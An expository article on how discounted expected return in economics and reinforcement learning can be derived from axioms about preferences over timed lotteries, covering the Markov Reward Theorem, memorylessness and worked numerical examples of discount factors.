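# Deriving discounted expected return from axioms about timing, and what the discount factor says about preference

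## What is a discount factor, and what does it mean to derive one from preferences?

A discount factor is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step the reward is delayed. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 times as much as the same reward now, and a reward two steps away counts for 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81 times as much. Economists use discount factors to model saving and consumption, and computer scientists use them in reinforcement learning to define the goal of programs that learn by trial and error. In both fields, people wrote down the discounted sum of rewards first and looked for a justification later. One way to justify it is to derive it from preferences, which means assuming only that an agent's ranking of possible futures meets certain conditions and proving that the ranking must then agree with a discounted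 sum.

### Events, histories and returns

An event, written t, is one step of experience. In reinforcement learning, it consists of one observation and the action the agent takes in response. A history is a finite sequence of events, and the empty history, written ε, contains none. Prepending an event t to a history h gives t·h, in which t happens first and everything in h happens one step later. A lottery is a probability distribution over histories, such as a coin toss that leads to one history on heads and another on tails. Prepending t to a lottery A gives t·A, in which t happens for certain, followed by a history drawn at random from A. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) uses this set-up for one of the main theorems on the subject.

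A reward, r(t), is a number credited to a single event. The return of a history is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by the discount factors of the events before it. If every event has the same factor γ, a history with rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on has the return

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Economists call this exponential discounting, because the weight of a reward n steps away is γ to the power n. Take three events with a reward of 1 each and γ = 0.9. The return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. One can also compute it from the back. The last event alone is worth 1, the last two are worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and all three are worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71. The second method applies one rule over and over:

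return of t·h = r(t) + γ × return of h

The same rule applies when the factor differs between events, with γ(t) replacing γ. If the middle event had a factor of 0.5, the last two events would be worth 1.5 and the whole history would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35.

The best course of action can depend on γ. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) compares three options, of which the first gives reward soonest. At γ = 0.2 the first is best. At γ = 0.9 their discounted returns are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. An agent that maximized long-run average reward per step would choose the third.

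### Where the formula came from

Economists wrote about choice over time for a century before they had this formula. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, trace the topic to the Scottish economist John Rae, who in 1834 explained saving by a mixture of motives: the wish to leave something to others, self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the pull of immediate pleasure. Irving Fisher, in 1930, drew the choice as a diagram with this year's consumption on one axis and next year's on the other, a method that was hard to extend beyond two periods. Paul Samuelson's five-page article of 1937 handled any number of periods by compressing all the motives into one parameter. In his model, consumption k periods from now contributes its utility multiplied by

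D(k) = (1/(1+ρ))ᵏ

where ρ is the discount rate. The discount factor is simply γ = 1/(1+ρ), so a rate of about 11 per cent per period gives γ = 0.9.

*Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Samuelson's main aim was to measure utility, and that he used choices over time to do it. He imagined a person who receives a sum of money and spends it over a period, while the unspent part earns interest at a rate r. If this person discounts future utility at a constant rate π and maximises the discounted total, the extra utility from a little more spending at time t must be proportional to e raised to the power (π − r)t. An observer who sees the pattern of spending can therefore work out the shape of the utility function. An experiment can also determine π, since a person who spends evenly over time must have π equal to r.

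Samuelson made the rate constant "for simplicity" and called the assumption that people maximise such a total arbitrary. Economists still adopted the model quickly. Frederick and colleagues attribute its success largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest, not to research confirming it. The first derivation from axioms, by Tjalling Koopmans, came only in 1960.

Reinforcement learning took its version of the discount factor from Markov decision processes, in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) points out that Richard Bellman's classic 1957 study of these processes arose from a problem about replacing equipment. Discounting lets us compare processes that never end by their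 total reward. Without it, a reward of 1 at every step and a reward of 2 at every step both add up to infinity, so we can't rank them by their totals. According to *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021), Ronald Howard addressed this problem in 1960 by using the average reward per step, and David Blackwell did so in 1962 by using the discounted total, which Bellman had studied earlier.

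Discounting keeps the total finite because the weights on later rewards shrink fast enough. If no reward exceeds R in size and γ is below 1, the discounted total cannot exceed R/(1 − γ), which is 10 when R = 1 and γ = 0.9. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still defines its decision process with γ strictly between 0 and 1 and derives the same bound.

Researchers have said openly that discounting is mathematically convenient. Kaelbling and colleagues interpreted γ as an interest rate, as the probability of living another step, or as "a mathematical trick to bound the infinite sum", and named mathematical tractability as a dominant reason for the discounted model's popularity. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses discounting to avoid the "technical problem" that an infinite sum of rewards may diverge. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011)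 calls the fixed rate simple and elegant but warns readers to check that discounting suits the problem at hand. It clearly suits some problems, because money loses value over time or a robot may break down at any moment. In others, the designer adds γ to a task that has no such feature, and the fact that the sum then converges is no evidence of what anyone prefers. Pitis wrote in 2019 that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet given a direct axiomatic justification of the Markov decision process as a model of rationality in general.

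The lack of one matters because of the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004. It is the claim that whatever people mean by a goal or purpose can be restated as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, received step by step. If that is false, some goals lie beyond any agent that only maximises reward, however capable it is. Bowling and colleagues, who allowed the total to be discounted, found that the hypothesis is true exactly when preferences satisfy four standard axioms about choice under risk and a fifth about timing. The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, concerns two ways of arranging which prospect comes later.

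### What a representation theorem shows

A result of this kind is a representation theorem, which proves that preferences satisfy given axioms if and only if a given formula describes them. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, some choice of rewards and discount factors reproduces its whole ranking. Conversely, if the formula reproduces an agent's ranking, its preferences must satisfy the axioms. Critics of discounting can use this converse, because if they find one reasonable preference that breaks an axiom, no choice of rewards and discount factors can express it.

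A person's preferences can fit a discounted sum even if the person has never added up a reward. Samuelson's Nobel lecture gives the example of a ball that rolls down an inclined plane "as if" to minimise a certain integral. This description helps physicists predict the motion, but it doesn't imply that the ball minimises anything deliberately. Fievet finds the same caution in the 1937 article, which treats the discounted integral as the economist's way of representing a choice and leaves open whether it resembles anything in the chooser's head.

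A representation theorem also does not give us a reason to accept its axioms. It does let us debate the axioms instead of the formula, which helps because each axiom describes a pattern of choice that a reader can picture and judge.

### The four axioms of expected utility

Pitis starts from the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made standard in the 1940s, as do Bowling and colleagues and *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022). A ≽ B means that the agent likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B, and A ∼ B means that it is indifferent between them. The lottery pA + (1−p)B yields A with probability p and B otherwise.

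*Completeness* requires that for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. A person offered an apple or a banana may prefer one or like them equally, but can't have no view. Someone who finds justice and mercy impossible to compare violates the axiom. Some versions of the theory, beginning with Robert Aumann's in 1962, drop it.

*Transitivity* requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as juice, must like tea at least as much as juice.

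Under the *independence* axiom, for any A, B and C, and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. Bowling and colleagues illustrate this with two coins that have the same probability p of landing heads. Heads wins an apple with the first coin and a banana with the second, while tails wins chocolate with either. Anyone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, whatever the value of p. This axiom met with scepticism when the theory was new. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend it by supposing that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. If it shows tails, the person gets chocolate whichever coin they chose, so the choice makes no difference. If it shows heads, the choice is between an apple and a banana, and the person already prefers the apple.

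Under the *continuity* axiom, if A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1−p)C ∼ B for some probability p. Suppose someone prefers a concert to a film, and a film to staying at home. If they can either see the film for sure or gamble between the concert and staying at home, they will gamble when the concert is almost certain and refuse when it is very unlikely. At some probability in between, they will be indifferent.

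By the expected utility theorem, preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if some utility function u assigns every outcome a number such that A ≽ B exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under A as under B. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh build such a function from break-even points, and the same method works for choosing an evening. The best option, the concert, gets utility 1, and the worst, staying at home, gets utility 0. If the person is indifferent between the film and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of the concert and a 0.4 chance of staying at home, the film has utility 0.6. Similarly, a walk has utility 0.25 if it is as good as a gamble with a 0.25 chance of the concert and a 0.75 chance of staying at home.

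We can use these numbers to work out preferences the person hasn't been asked about. Suppose they must choose between the walk and a fair coin toss that gives them either the film or home. By independence, we can replace the film in the coin toss with the gamble that is equally good. The toss is then equivalent to a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance of the concert. The walk is equivalent to a 0.25 chance, so the person prefers the toss.

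### What the choice of scale leaves open

The person's preferences don't determine that the scale runs from 0 to 1. The table below gives the utilities just found, the same numbers multiplied by 20 with 50 added, and their square roots. The last row gives the expected utility of the coin toss on each scale.

| Evening | u | 20u + 50 | √u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 1 | 70 | 1 |
| Film | 0.6 | 62 | 0.775 |
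| Walk | 0.25 | 55 | 0.5 |
| Home | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Coin toss: film or home | 0.3 | 56 | 0.387 |

The scale 20u + 50 ranks everything as u does, including the coin toss. Taking square roots keeps the four evenings in the same order but puts the coin toss below the walk, so it describes a person with different preferences. Both examples illustrate the second half of the theorem, that u is unique up to a positive affine transformation, the same kind of transformation that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Every function au + b with a > 0 represents the same preferences through its expected values, and no other function does.

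Statements about preference must therefore hold on every such scale. "The film is 2.4 times as good as the walk" does not, since 0.6/0.25 is 2.4 but 62/55 is about 1.13. Ratios of differences are the same on every such scale. For example, the gap between film and walk is 0.35 of the gap between concert and home on both scales (0.35/1 on the first and 7/20 on the second).

If two utility functions represent the same preferences over lotteries by their expected values, one equals a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Later proofs rely on this uniqueness result directly. A discount factor is a ratio of differences in utility, so neither the multiple nor the constant affects it. For example, if prepending an event to two prospects shrinks the gap in utility between them to 0.9 of what it was, that ratio is 0.9 under every utility function that represents the same preferences in this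 way. Preferences determine rewards less precisely, because doubling every utility doubles every reward. Theorists remove the constant by setting the utility of the empty history to 0, which leaves only the positive multiple free.

### What the four axioms leave out

If the outcomes are histories instead of evenings, the theorem assigns a utility to every history, but it does not relate a history's utility to the utilities of its parts. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh write that, under the four axioms alone, each history is "an entirely independent entity".

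An agent may satisfy all four axioms and still assign a utility of 0 to the empty history, 1 to event a alone, 1 to event b alone, 5 to a followed by b, and 0 to b followed by a. No discounted return with factors between 0 and 1 can match these utilities. The one-event histories require both rewards to be 1, so the return must be at most 2 for a followed by b (1 plus the discount factor of a) and at least 1 for b followed by a.

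Bowling and colleagues consider a way to divide even such utilities into rewards, which is to credit each event t with the change it makes to the utility of the history h before it, u(h·t) − u(h), where h·t is h followed by t. In the example, b then earns 1 when it comes first and 4 when it follows a, while a earns 1 when it comes first and −1 when it follows b. On this definition the reward hypothesis is true of every agent that satisfies the four axioms, but only trivially, since the reward for an event depends on everything that came before it, and computing it requires remembering the entire history. A reward that depends only on the event, with a discount factor applied to later rewards, requires a further axiom about how preferences between two prospects change when the same event comes before both.

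## How does an indifference about timing lead to a discounted sum of rewards?

Suppose a fair coin will decide whether someone spends next week by the sea or doing tax returns. Before the toss, they must choose one of the two weeks to put an hour in a waiting room before, and they will wait only if that week comes up. Whichever they choose, each week has a probability of one half, and so does the hour in the waiting room. The choice only affects which week would start late. Someone who doesn't discount will be indifferent, however much they prefer the sea. An impatient person will put the hour before the tax returns, because they mind a delay more when something good comes after it.

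This indifference is the simplest case of the axiom about timing that Bowling and colleagues add to the four axioms of expected utility. If t is the hour in the waiting room and h₁ and h₂ are the two weeks, it reads

½(t·h₁) + ½h₂ ∼ ½(t·h₂) + ½h₁

An agent whose discount factor is always 1 satisfies this condition for every event and every pair of histories. An agent that discounts does not, but a biased coin can make it indifferent. The size of the bias depends on how much the agent discounts.

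### Unequal odds

To find the right bias, we need a way to compare differences in value using only preferences between lotteries. Suppose A is better than B by α times as much as C is better than D, where α is a positive number. In terms of utility,

u(A) − u(B) = α(u(C) − u(D))

Moving the negative terms across gives u(A) + αu(D) = u(B) + αu(C). Dividing both sides by 1 + α turns the weights into probabilities, so the same statement becomes an indifference between two lotteries:

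1/(1+α) A + α/(1+α) D ∼ 1/(1+α) B + α/(1+α) C

The last line doesn't mention utility, so an experimenter could check it by offering someone the choice. For the evenings in the previous section, the gap between the film and the walk was 0.35 of the gap between the concert and staying at home. With α = 0.35, the two probabilities are about 0.74 and 0.26. A 0.74 chance of the film and a 0.26 chance of staying at home should therefore be as good as a 0.74 chance of the walk and a 0.26 chance of the concert. Both lotteries have an expected utility of 0.444.

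Discounting is a statement of the same kind. It means that the gap in value between t·A and t·B is γ(t) times the gap between A and B. Substituting these four prospects into the indifference above, and writing γ for γ(t), gives the axiom of temporal γ-indifference:

1/(1+γ) (t·A) + γ/(1+γ) B ∼ 1/(1+γ) (t·B) + γ/(1+γ) A

The indifference must hold for every event t and all lotteries A and B, with γ(t) between 0 and 1. The left lottery delays A and the right one delays B. When γ(t) is 1, both probabilities are one half, as with the fair coin.

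For any two prospects that differ in value, t multiplies the gap between them by some number. The axiom requires this number to be the same for every pair. Each event may have its own factor, but the factor can't depend on what follows the event. It must also lie between 0 and 1, so a delay can't reverse a preference or widen a gap. The agent in the previous section that assigned 1 to event a, 1 to event b and 5 to a followed by b breaks this condition. For that agent, the gap between b and the empty history is 1, and putting a before both widens it to 4.

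### Finding the factor from the odds

Suppose prospect A has a utility of 10, prospect B has a utility of 0, and event t has a reward of 1 and a factor of 0.8. Then t·A is worth 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 and t·B is worth 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 1. The probabilities in the axiom are 1/1.8 = 5/9 and 0.8/1.8 = 4/9. A 5/9 chance of t·A with a 4/9 chance of B is worth 5/9 × 9 + 4/9 × 0 = 5. A 5/9 chance of t·B with a 4/9 chance of A is worth 5/9 × 1 + 4/9 × 10 = 5, so the agent is indifferent between delaying A and delaying B.

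Another agent has the same utilities for A and B and the same reward for t, but a factor of 0.5, so t·A is worth 6. At the same odds, delaying A is worth 3.33 and delaying B is still worth 5, so the agent prefers to delay B. It becomes indifferent when the probability of the delayed prospect rises to 2/3, as the table shows.

| Probability of the delayed prospect | γ = 0.8: delay A | γ = 0.8: delay B | γ = 0.5: delay A | γ = 0.5: delay B |
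|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 5/9 | 5 | 5 | 3.33 | 5 |
| 2/3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

If an agent becomes indifferent at probability p, its discount factor is γ = (1 − p)/p. A p of 5/9 gives 0.8 and a p of 2/3 gives 0.5. An experimenter can therefore measure γ(t) by varying the odds, without knowing the utility of A or B, as long as the agent prefers one to the other. The reward for t doesn't matter either, because t has the same probability in both lotteries and adds the same amount to each. If t were unpleasant, with a reward of −3, the agent with a factor of 0.8 would still be indifferent when p is 5/9, valuing both lotteries at 2.78.

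The same experiment can test the axiom. If the experimenter repeats it with the same event and a different pair of prospects, p should not change. If p changes, no single γ(t) describes the agent.

### The Markov Reward Theorem

A Markov reward is a reward that depends only on the latest event. According to the Markov Reward Theorem of Bowling and colleagues, an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms of expected utility and temporal γ-indifference if and only if a utility function u that ranks lotteries by its expected value also satisfies

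u(ε) = 0 and u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every event t and history h. The preferences determine the rewards up to a common positive multiple, and γ is the same function as in the axiom.

The proof begins with the expected utility theorem. The four axioms supply a utility function u, which we can shift so that u(ε) = 0. Define the reward for an event as the utility of the history that contains only that event, so that r(t) = u(t). Now apply temporal γ-indifference with any history h as A and the empty history as B. Since t·ε is just t, the axiom becomes

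1/(1+γ) (t·h) + γ/(1+γ) ε ∼ 1/(1+γ) t + γ/(1+γ) h

An agent that is indifferent between two lotteries gives them the same expected utility, so

[u(t·h) + γu(ε)]/(1+γ) = [u(t) + γu(h)]/(1+γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 + γ removes the denominators. The term γu(ε) is zero, and u(t) is r(t) by definition. What remains is

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

For the converse, suppose that this formula holds and that u ranks lotteries by its expected value. The expected utility theorem then gives the first four axioms. For the fifth, note that u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) whatever h is. For any two histories h₁ and h₂, therefore,

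u(t·h₁) − γ(t)u(h₁) = u(t·h₂) − γ(t)u(h₂)

Moving each negative term to the other side gives u(t·h₁) + γ(t)u(h₂) = u(t·h₂) + γ(t)u(h₁). Dividing both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives the expected utilities of the two lotteries in the axiom, so the agent must be indifferent between them. The argument extends from histories to lotteries because the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its histories.

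The first half of the proof uses the axiom only when one of the prospects is the empty history. The converse then shows that the axiom holds in every other case. So someone who satisfies the four axioms and accepts the indifference whenever they compare a history with the empty history must accept it for every pair of prospects.

The proof takes only a few lines because temporal γ-indifference is nearly the formula itself, restated as a choice between lotteries. A sceptic about discounting therefore has little reason to find the axiom more obvious than the formula, at least when γ is below 1. When γ is 1, there is an independent reason to accept the axiom, because the agent faces the same chance of the waiting room either way. No similar reason favours odds of 5 to 4 over any other odds, or explains why the odds should be the same for every pair of prospects. The restatement does make discounting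 testable, because we can observe whether someone's break-even odds stay the same across pairs of prospects.

Later papers treat the theorem as the standard result on the reward hypothesis. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes the hypothesis as axiomatically settled, and *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates the theorem for preferences over policies (rules for choosing actions). The hypothesis is settled only in the sense that the theorem identifies which preferences Markov rewards can express. Whether people's goals are among them is still an open question. Other axioms can lead to a formula of the same form. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), for example, combines expected utility with dynamic consistency, which requires today's preferences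 about tomorrow's actions to match tomorrow's preferences.

### From one step to a whole history

The formula covers only the first event of a history, but we can apply it again to what remains. For a history of three events,

u(t₁t₂t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)u(t₂t₃)

= r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)u(t₃)

= r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃)

The last event's factor doesn't appear because it would multiply the utility of the empty history, which is 0. In longer histories too, each reward is weighted by the product of the factors of all earlier events. The sum of these weighted rewards is the return, and the agent ranks lotteries by its expected value. Histories that never end require a further assumption, because the formula stops only when it reaches the empty history.

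Bowling and colleagues also consider the case where the preferences belong to a designer, who builds a separate agent to pursue a goal. The designer may see more than the agent does, so the histories in the theorem become sequences of the designer's observations. The designer applies the discount before passing on each reward. With three rewards of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent receives 1, then 0.9, then 0.81. It only has to add these up, so it needs no discount factor of its own.

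### One factor for every event

The theorem's return is more general than exponential discounting because the weight on a reward depends on which events come before it, so two rewards at the same distance can have different weights. If event s has a factor of 0.5 and event t has a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 2.5 after two occurrences of s and 8.1 after two occurrences of t.

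To obtain exponential discounting, we must add a premise that none of the five axioms implies, namely that γ(t) is the same number γ for every event. The product of n factors is then γⁿ. In terms of choices, the premise means that the break-even odds are the same whichever event causes the delay. For example, an hour in a waiting room and an hour at a party must shrink the difference between two later prospects by the same proportion, even if the two hours have very different rewards.

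Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, adapt temporal γ-indifference to a fixed discount and call the result Fixed Discount Indifference. They study agents that may care about more than the average return, such as an agent that tries to land close to a target. Their axiom therefore concerns preferences between probability distributions over returns, and these returns already contain a fixed factor γ. Multiplying a return by γ takes the place of putting an event before a prospect. The axiom requires one number α, greater than 0 and at most 1, such that for any two uncertain returns G and G′

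1/(1+α) (γG) + α/(1+α) G′ ∼ 1/(1+α) (γG′) + α/(1+α) G

The expressions again stand for lotteries, so the one on the left gives the return γG with probability 1/(1+α) and G′ otherwise. The odds depend on α, which can differ from γ. For agents that satisfy the four axioms of expected utility, Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that the new axiom holds exactly when

u(γc) − u(0) = α(u(c) − u(0))

for every return c. If utility is simply the return, α equals γ. Suppose instead that an agent wants its return to be exactly 10, and loses utility equal to the square of the amount by which it misses. If c is now the return minus 10, utility is −c², and multiplying c by 0.9 multiplies the utility by 0.81. The agent's odds then reveal an α of 0.81, although the factor inside the return is 0.9.

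Some agents have no such α. For example, an agent might care only whether its return exceeds 1. Multiplying a return of 2 by 0.9 doesn't affect how good the outcome is for this agent, because the return stays above 1, but multiplying a return of 1.05 by 0.9 makes the outcome worse, because the return falls below 1.

When the axiom holds, Ávila Pires and colleagues can convert such a goal into an ordinary discounted sum with factor α, but the agent must keep a running record of how far it still is from the target, which they call its stock. In the example, the new reward for each step is the reduction in the squared miss. The agent starts 10 short. An original reward of 4 leaves it 6 short, so the new reward is 100 − 36 = 64. Because later rewards count for only 0.9 as much, it now needs 6/0.9, or 6.67, from the next step. An original reward of 6 leaves it 0.67 short, and the new reward is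 44.44 − 0.44 = 44. With α = 0.81, the new discounted sum is 64 + 0.81 × 44 = 99.64. Calculating directly from the original rewards gives the same result. The original return is 4 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.4, which misses the target by 0.6, so the squared miss falls from 100 to 0.36, a reduction of 99.64.

### What it means to set the empty history to zero

Setting u(ε) = 0 changes no preference, but it makes the sign of a reward meaningful. The reward for an event is positive if the agent prefers that event alone to nothing, negative if it prefers nothing, and zero if it is indifferent.

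Adding the same constant to every reward can therefore change the agent's preferences. Ávila Pires and colleagues describe the common practice of making an agent reach a goal quickly by giving it a constant negative reward at every step and ending the task when it succeeds. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.9, success in 5 steps has a return of −4.10 and success in 10 steps has a return of −6.51, so the agent prefers the shorter route. If the designer adds 2 to every reward, the returns become 4.10 and 6.51, and the agent prefers the longer route.

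Adding a constant c to every reward does not change the ranking of histories when they all have the same length and all events share one factor. The return of each history of n events rises by the same amount, c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹). If the factors differ between events, adding c can change the ranking even among histories of equal length. The return of a two-event history rises by c(1 + γ(t₁)), where γ(t₁) is the factor of its first event, so for positive c it rises more when that factor is higher.

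A payment at the end of each history would cancel the effect of adding a constant to every reward. With γ = 0.9, suppose the designer adds 1 to every reward and also pays 10 when the history ends. A history of one event gains 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. A history of two events gains 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 10, and histories of every other length also gain 10. The final payment equals the value of receiving 1 at every step forever, so the agent loses nothing by stopping. The theorem's formula has no final payment, because u(ε) is 0. An agent therefore prefers to prolong a history when every reward is positive and to cut it short when every reward is negative.

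The derivation assumes that the agent can compare the empty history with other histories. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* formally defines the set of histories as starting with histories of one event, but the proof also needs the empty history. Without it, the axiom would still relate u(t·h) to u(h) for longer histories, but the utilities of one-event histories could take any values. The last event of a history could then count for more or less than the same event would earlier in the history.

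### Events that end an episode

When γ(t) is 0, the probabilities in the axiom are 1 and 0, and the axiom reduces to t·A ∼ t·B for all A and B. This means the agent doesn't care what happens after t. This breaks memorylessness, since the agent may prefer A to B but be indifferent between them when t comes first.

In reinforcement learning, a factor of 0 can represent the end of an episode, such as the final move of a game. Suppose a game has rewards of 1, 1 and 5, with factors of 0.9, 0.9 and 0. The return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.95. Every later reward is multiplied by 0, so the agent ignores any games that come afterwards.

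Bowling and colleagues use this to bring several goals under one theorem. If γ(t) is 1 for every event, the agent adds up rewards without discounting, and this case also covers comparisons of average reward per step. If γ(t) is a constant below 1, the agent discounts exponentially. If γ(t) is 0 for some events, the task can have episodes. Researchers usually choose between these goals when they set up a problem, but in the theorem the goal follows from the agent's preferences, because its break-even odds determine γ(t).

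A task with episodes violates the premise that every event has the same discount factor, even if the designer uses a constant discount within each episode, because the factor is 0 for the final event and, say, 0.9 for all the others. Strict exponential discounting therefore excludes even an ordinary game with a discount and a final move.

### Constructing rewards and factors from choices

The theorem guarantees that suitable rewards and factors exist, and Bowling and colleagues also give a procedure for finding them. The procedure asks an agent to compare only very short histories: the empty history, each event alone, and each event twice in a row. The double histories reveal the factors. By the formula, u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)u(t), and since r(t) is u(t), this equals (1 + γ(t))u(t). Therefore

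γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1

The procedure first sorts the short histories from worst to best by comparing them in pairs. It then uses the method of break-even points from the previous section to give each one a utility, on a scale that runs from the worst of these histories to the best. Finally, it shifts the scale so that the empty history has utility 0, takes the utility of each single event as its reward, and calculates the factors from the equation above.

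For example, an agent has two events: a swim with a reward of 1 and a factor of 0.8, and a dental filling with a reward of −2 and a factor of 0.5. The procedure can use only the agent's choices, not these numbers, and those choices lead to the results below.

| History | Break-even chance of the best | Utility after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Two swims | 1 | 0.375 |
| One swim | 0.833 | 0.208 |
| Empty history | 0.625 | 0 |
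| One filling | 0.208 | −0.417 |
| Two fillings | 0 | −0.625 |

The factor for the swim is 0.375/0.208 − 1 = 0.8, and the factor for the filling is 0.625/0.417 − 1 = 0.5. The rewards are 0.208 and −0.417, which are the original 1 and −2 divided by 4.8, a scale factor that no procedure could recover from choices alone.

The procedure needs few comparisons. For an agent with 10 possible events, it has to place only 21 short histories on the scale. The return formula then gives the utility of every longer history, including all 100,000 histories of five events. Sorting the n short histories is the slowest part, and the number of comparisons grows in proportion to n log n. The search for a break-even point should be a bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of possible probabilities. But the published pseudocode starts with a probability of 1 and multiplies it by 3/2 for any history better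 than the worst one, which gives an impossible probability of 1.5.

The equation for γ(t) fails when u(t) is 0, because u(t·t) is then 0 as well. An agent that is indifferent between an event and nothing may still discount whatever comes after it. In that case we can replace the second t with any history h whose utility is not 0 and use

γ(t) = (u(t·h) − u(t))/u(h)

The discount factor equals the utility of a neutral event followed by a swim, divided by the utility of the swim alone. If every history has a utility of 0, the agent is indifferent between all of them, and any discount factor fits its preferences.

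Small rewards also make the estimate sensitive to error. In the example, if the search returns a break-even chance for one swim of 0.823 instead of 0.833, the estimated factor rises from 0.8 to 0.89, and if it returns 0.843, the factor falls to 0.72. A history h with a utility further from 0 would make the estimate less sensitive, since the same mistake would be a smaller share of the gap.

The procedure also assumes that the agent satisfies all five axioms. It tests each event only on its own and before a copy of itself, so it can return rewards and factors even for an agent whose preferences violate temporal γ-indifference. To detect the violation, an experimenter would have to check whether the results predict the agent's choices between other histories, such as a swim followed by a filling and the reverse. With the numbers above, the first has a utility of 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 on the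 original scale and the second −2 + 0.5 × 1 = −1.5. If the agent prefers to have the filling first, no rewards and factors fit all its choices.

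## Why can the discount factor differ from one event to another?

Temporal γ-indifference has the discount factor built into it, because γ sets the odds in the two lotteries. A condition that mentions neither odds nor factors leads to almost the same formula. Someone who prefers a flight to Rome to a flight to Oslo should presumably still prefer it if an hour in the departure lounge comes before either flight. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh turn this thought into an axiom, memorylessness. For every event t and all lotteries A and B,

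A ≽ B exactly when t·A ≽ t·B

An agent with such preferences can forget its past, because the past never changes which future it prefers. In a Markov decision process, if every policy has a well-defined expected utility, some optimal policy depends only on the current state.

By itself, the axiom constrains only the order of prospects, so the hour in the lounge can widen or narrow the gap between Rome and Oslo as long as Rome is still preferred. Together with the four axioms of expected utility, however, it implies that the hour multiplies every such gap by the same factor.

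### Why the same order implies a fixed multiplier

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that preferences satisfy the four axioms and memorylessness if and only if each event has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) such that

u(ε) = 0 and u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h)

The proof uses memorylessness, which implies that u(t·A) ranks all lotteries A exactly as u(A) does. Since utility is unique up to a positive multiple and a constant, u(t·A) equals r(t) + m(t)u(A) for some r(t) and some positive m(t).

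An example shows why the utility of t·A is a straight-line function of the utility of A. Suppose an agent gives prospects B and W utilities of 10 and 0, and gives t·B and t·W, the same prospects preceded by event t, utilities of 31 and 1. If A has a utility of 4, the agent is indifferent between A and a gamble with a 0.4 chance of B and a 0.6 chance of W. By memorylessness, it is still indifferent when t comes before both. But t followed by that gamble is the same as a 0.4 chance of t·B and a 0.6 chance of t·W, so t·A has a utility of 0.4 × 31 + 0.6 × 1 = 13. In general, if a prospect has a utility of x, t followed by that prospect has a utility of 1 + 3x. The multiplier is the ratio of the two utility gaps, (31 − 1)/(10 − 0) = 3, and it is positive because memorylessness requires the agent to prefer t·B to t·W, just as it prefers B to W. The constant is again u(t), the utility of the event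 alone.

If A is better than B, we can write B as a gamble between A and W and get the same line. Bowling and colleagues give a version of this proof that starts from the best and worst prospects, but any two prospects that differ in value will do. This matters because the best and worst may not exist. For example, an agent that earns 1 for every event and never discounts has no best history. The argument needs gambles, because a curved function such as the square root also keeps sure prospects in order.

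Preferences determine the multiplier m(t) uniquely unless the agent is indifferent between everything that can follow t. In the set-up of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, an event is a move from one state to another, and the next event must start where the last one ended. If everything that can follow a move has zero value to the agent, the move's multiplier is only ever applied to zero, so any positive number represents the same preferences.

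### Multipliers without impatience

The proof doesn't involve delay. The multiplier measures how much an event increases or reduces the differences in value between the futures that may follow it, and an event can do this for many reasons.

Someone might buy tickets in several raffles and care only about the chance of winning at least one prize. A ticket with a 0.3 chance of winning has a reward of 0.3 and a multiplier of 0.7, because later tickets matter only if this one loses. If the next ticket has a 0.5 chance, the pair is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. In the opposite order, it is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The order makes no difference, so this buyer is not impatient. Yet every ticket discounts the ones after it, and tickets with a higher chance of winning discount them more.

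A multiplier can also exceed 1. In a card game, a card that doubles all the points a player scores afterwards has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 2, because it makes the rest of the game matter more.

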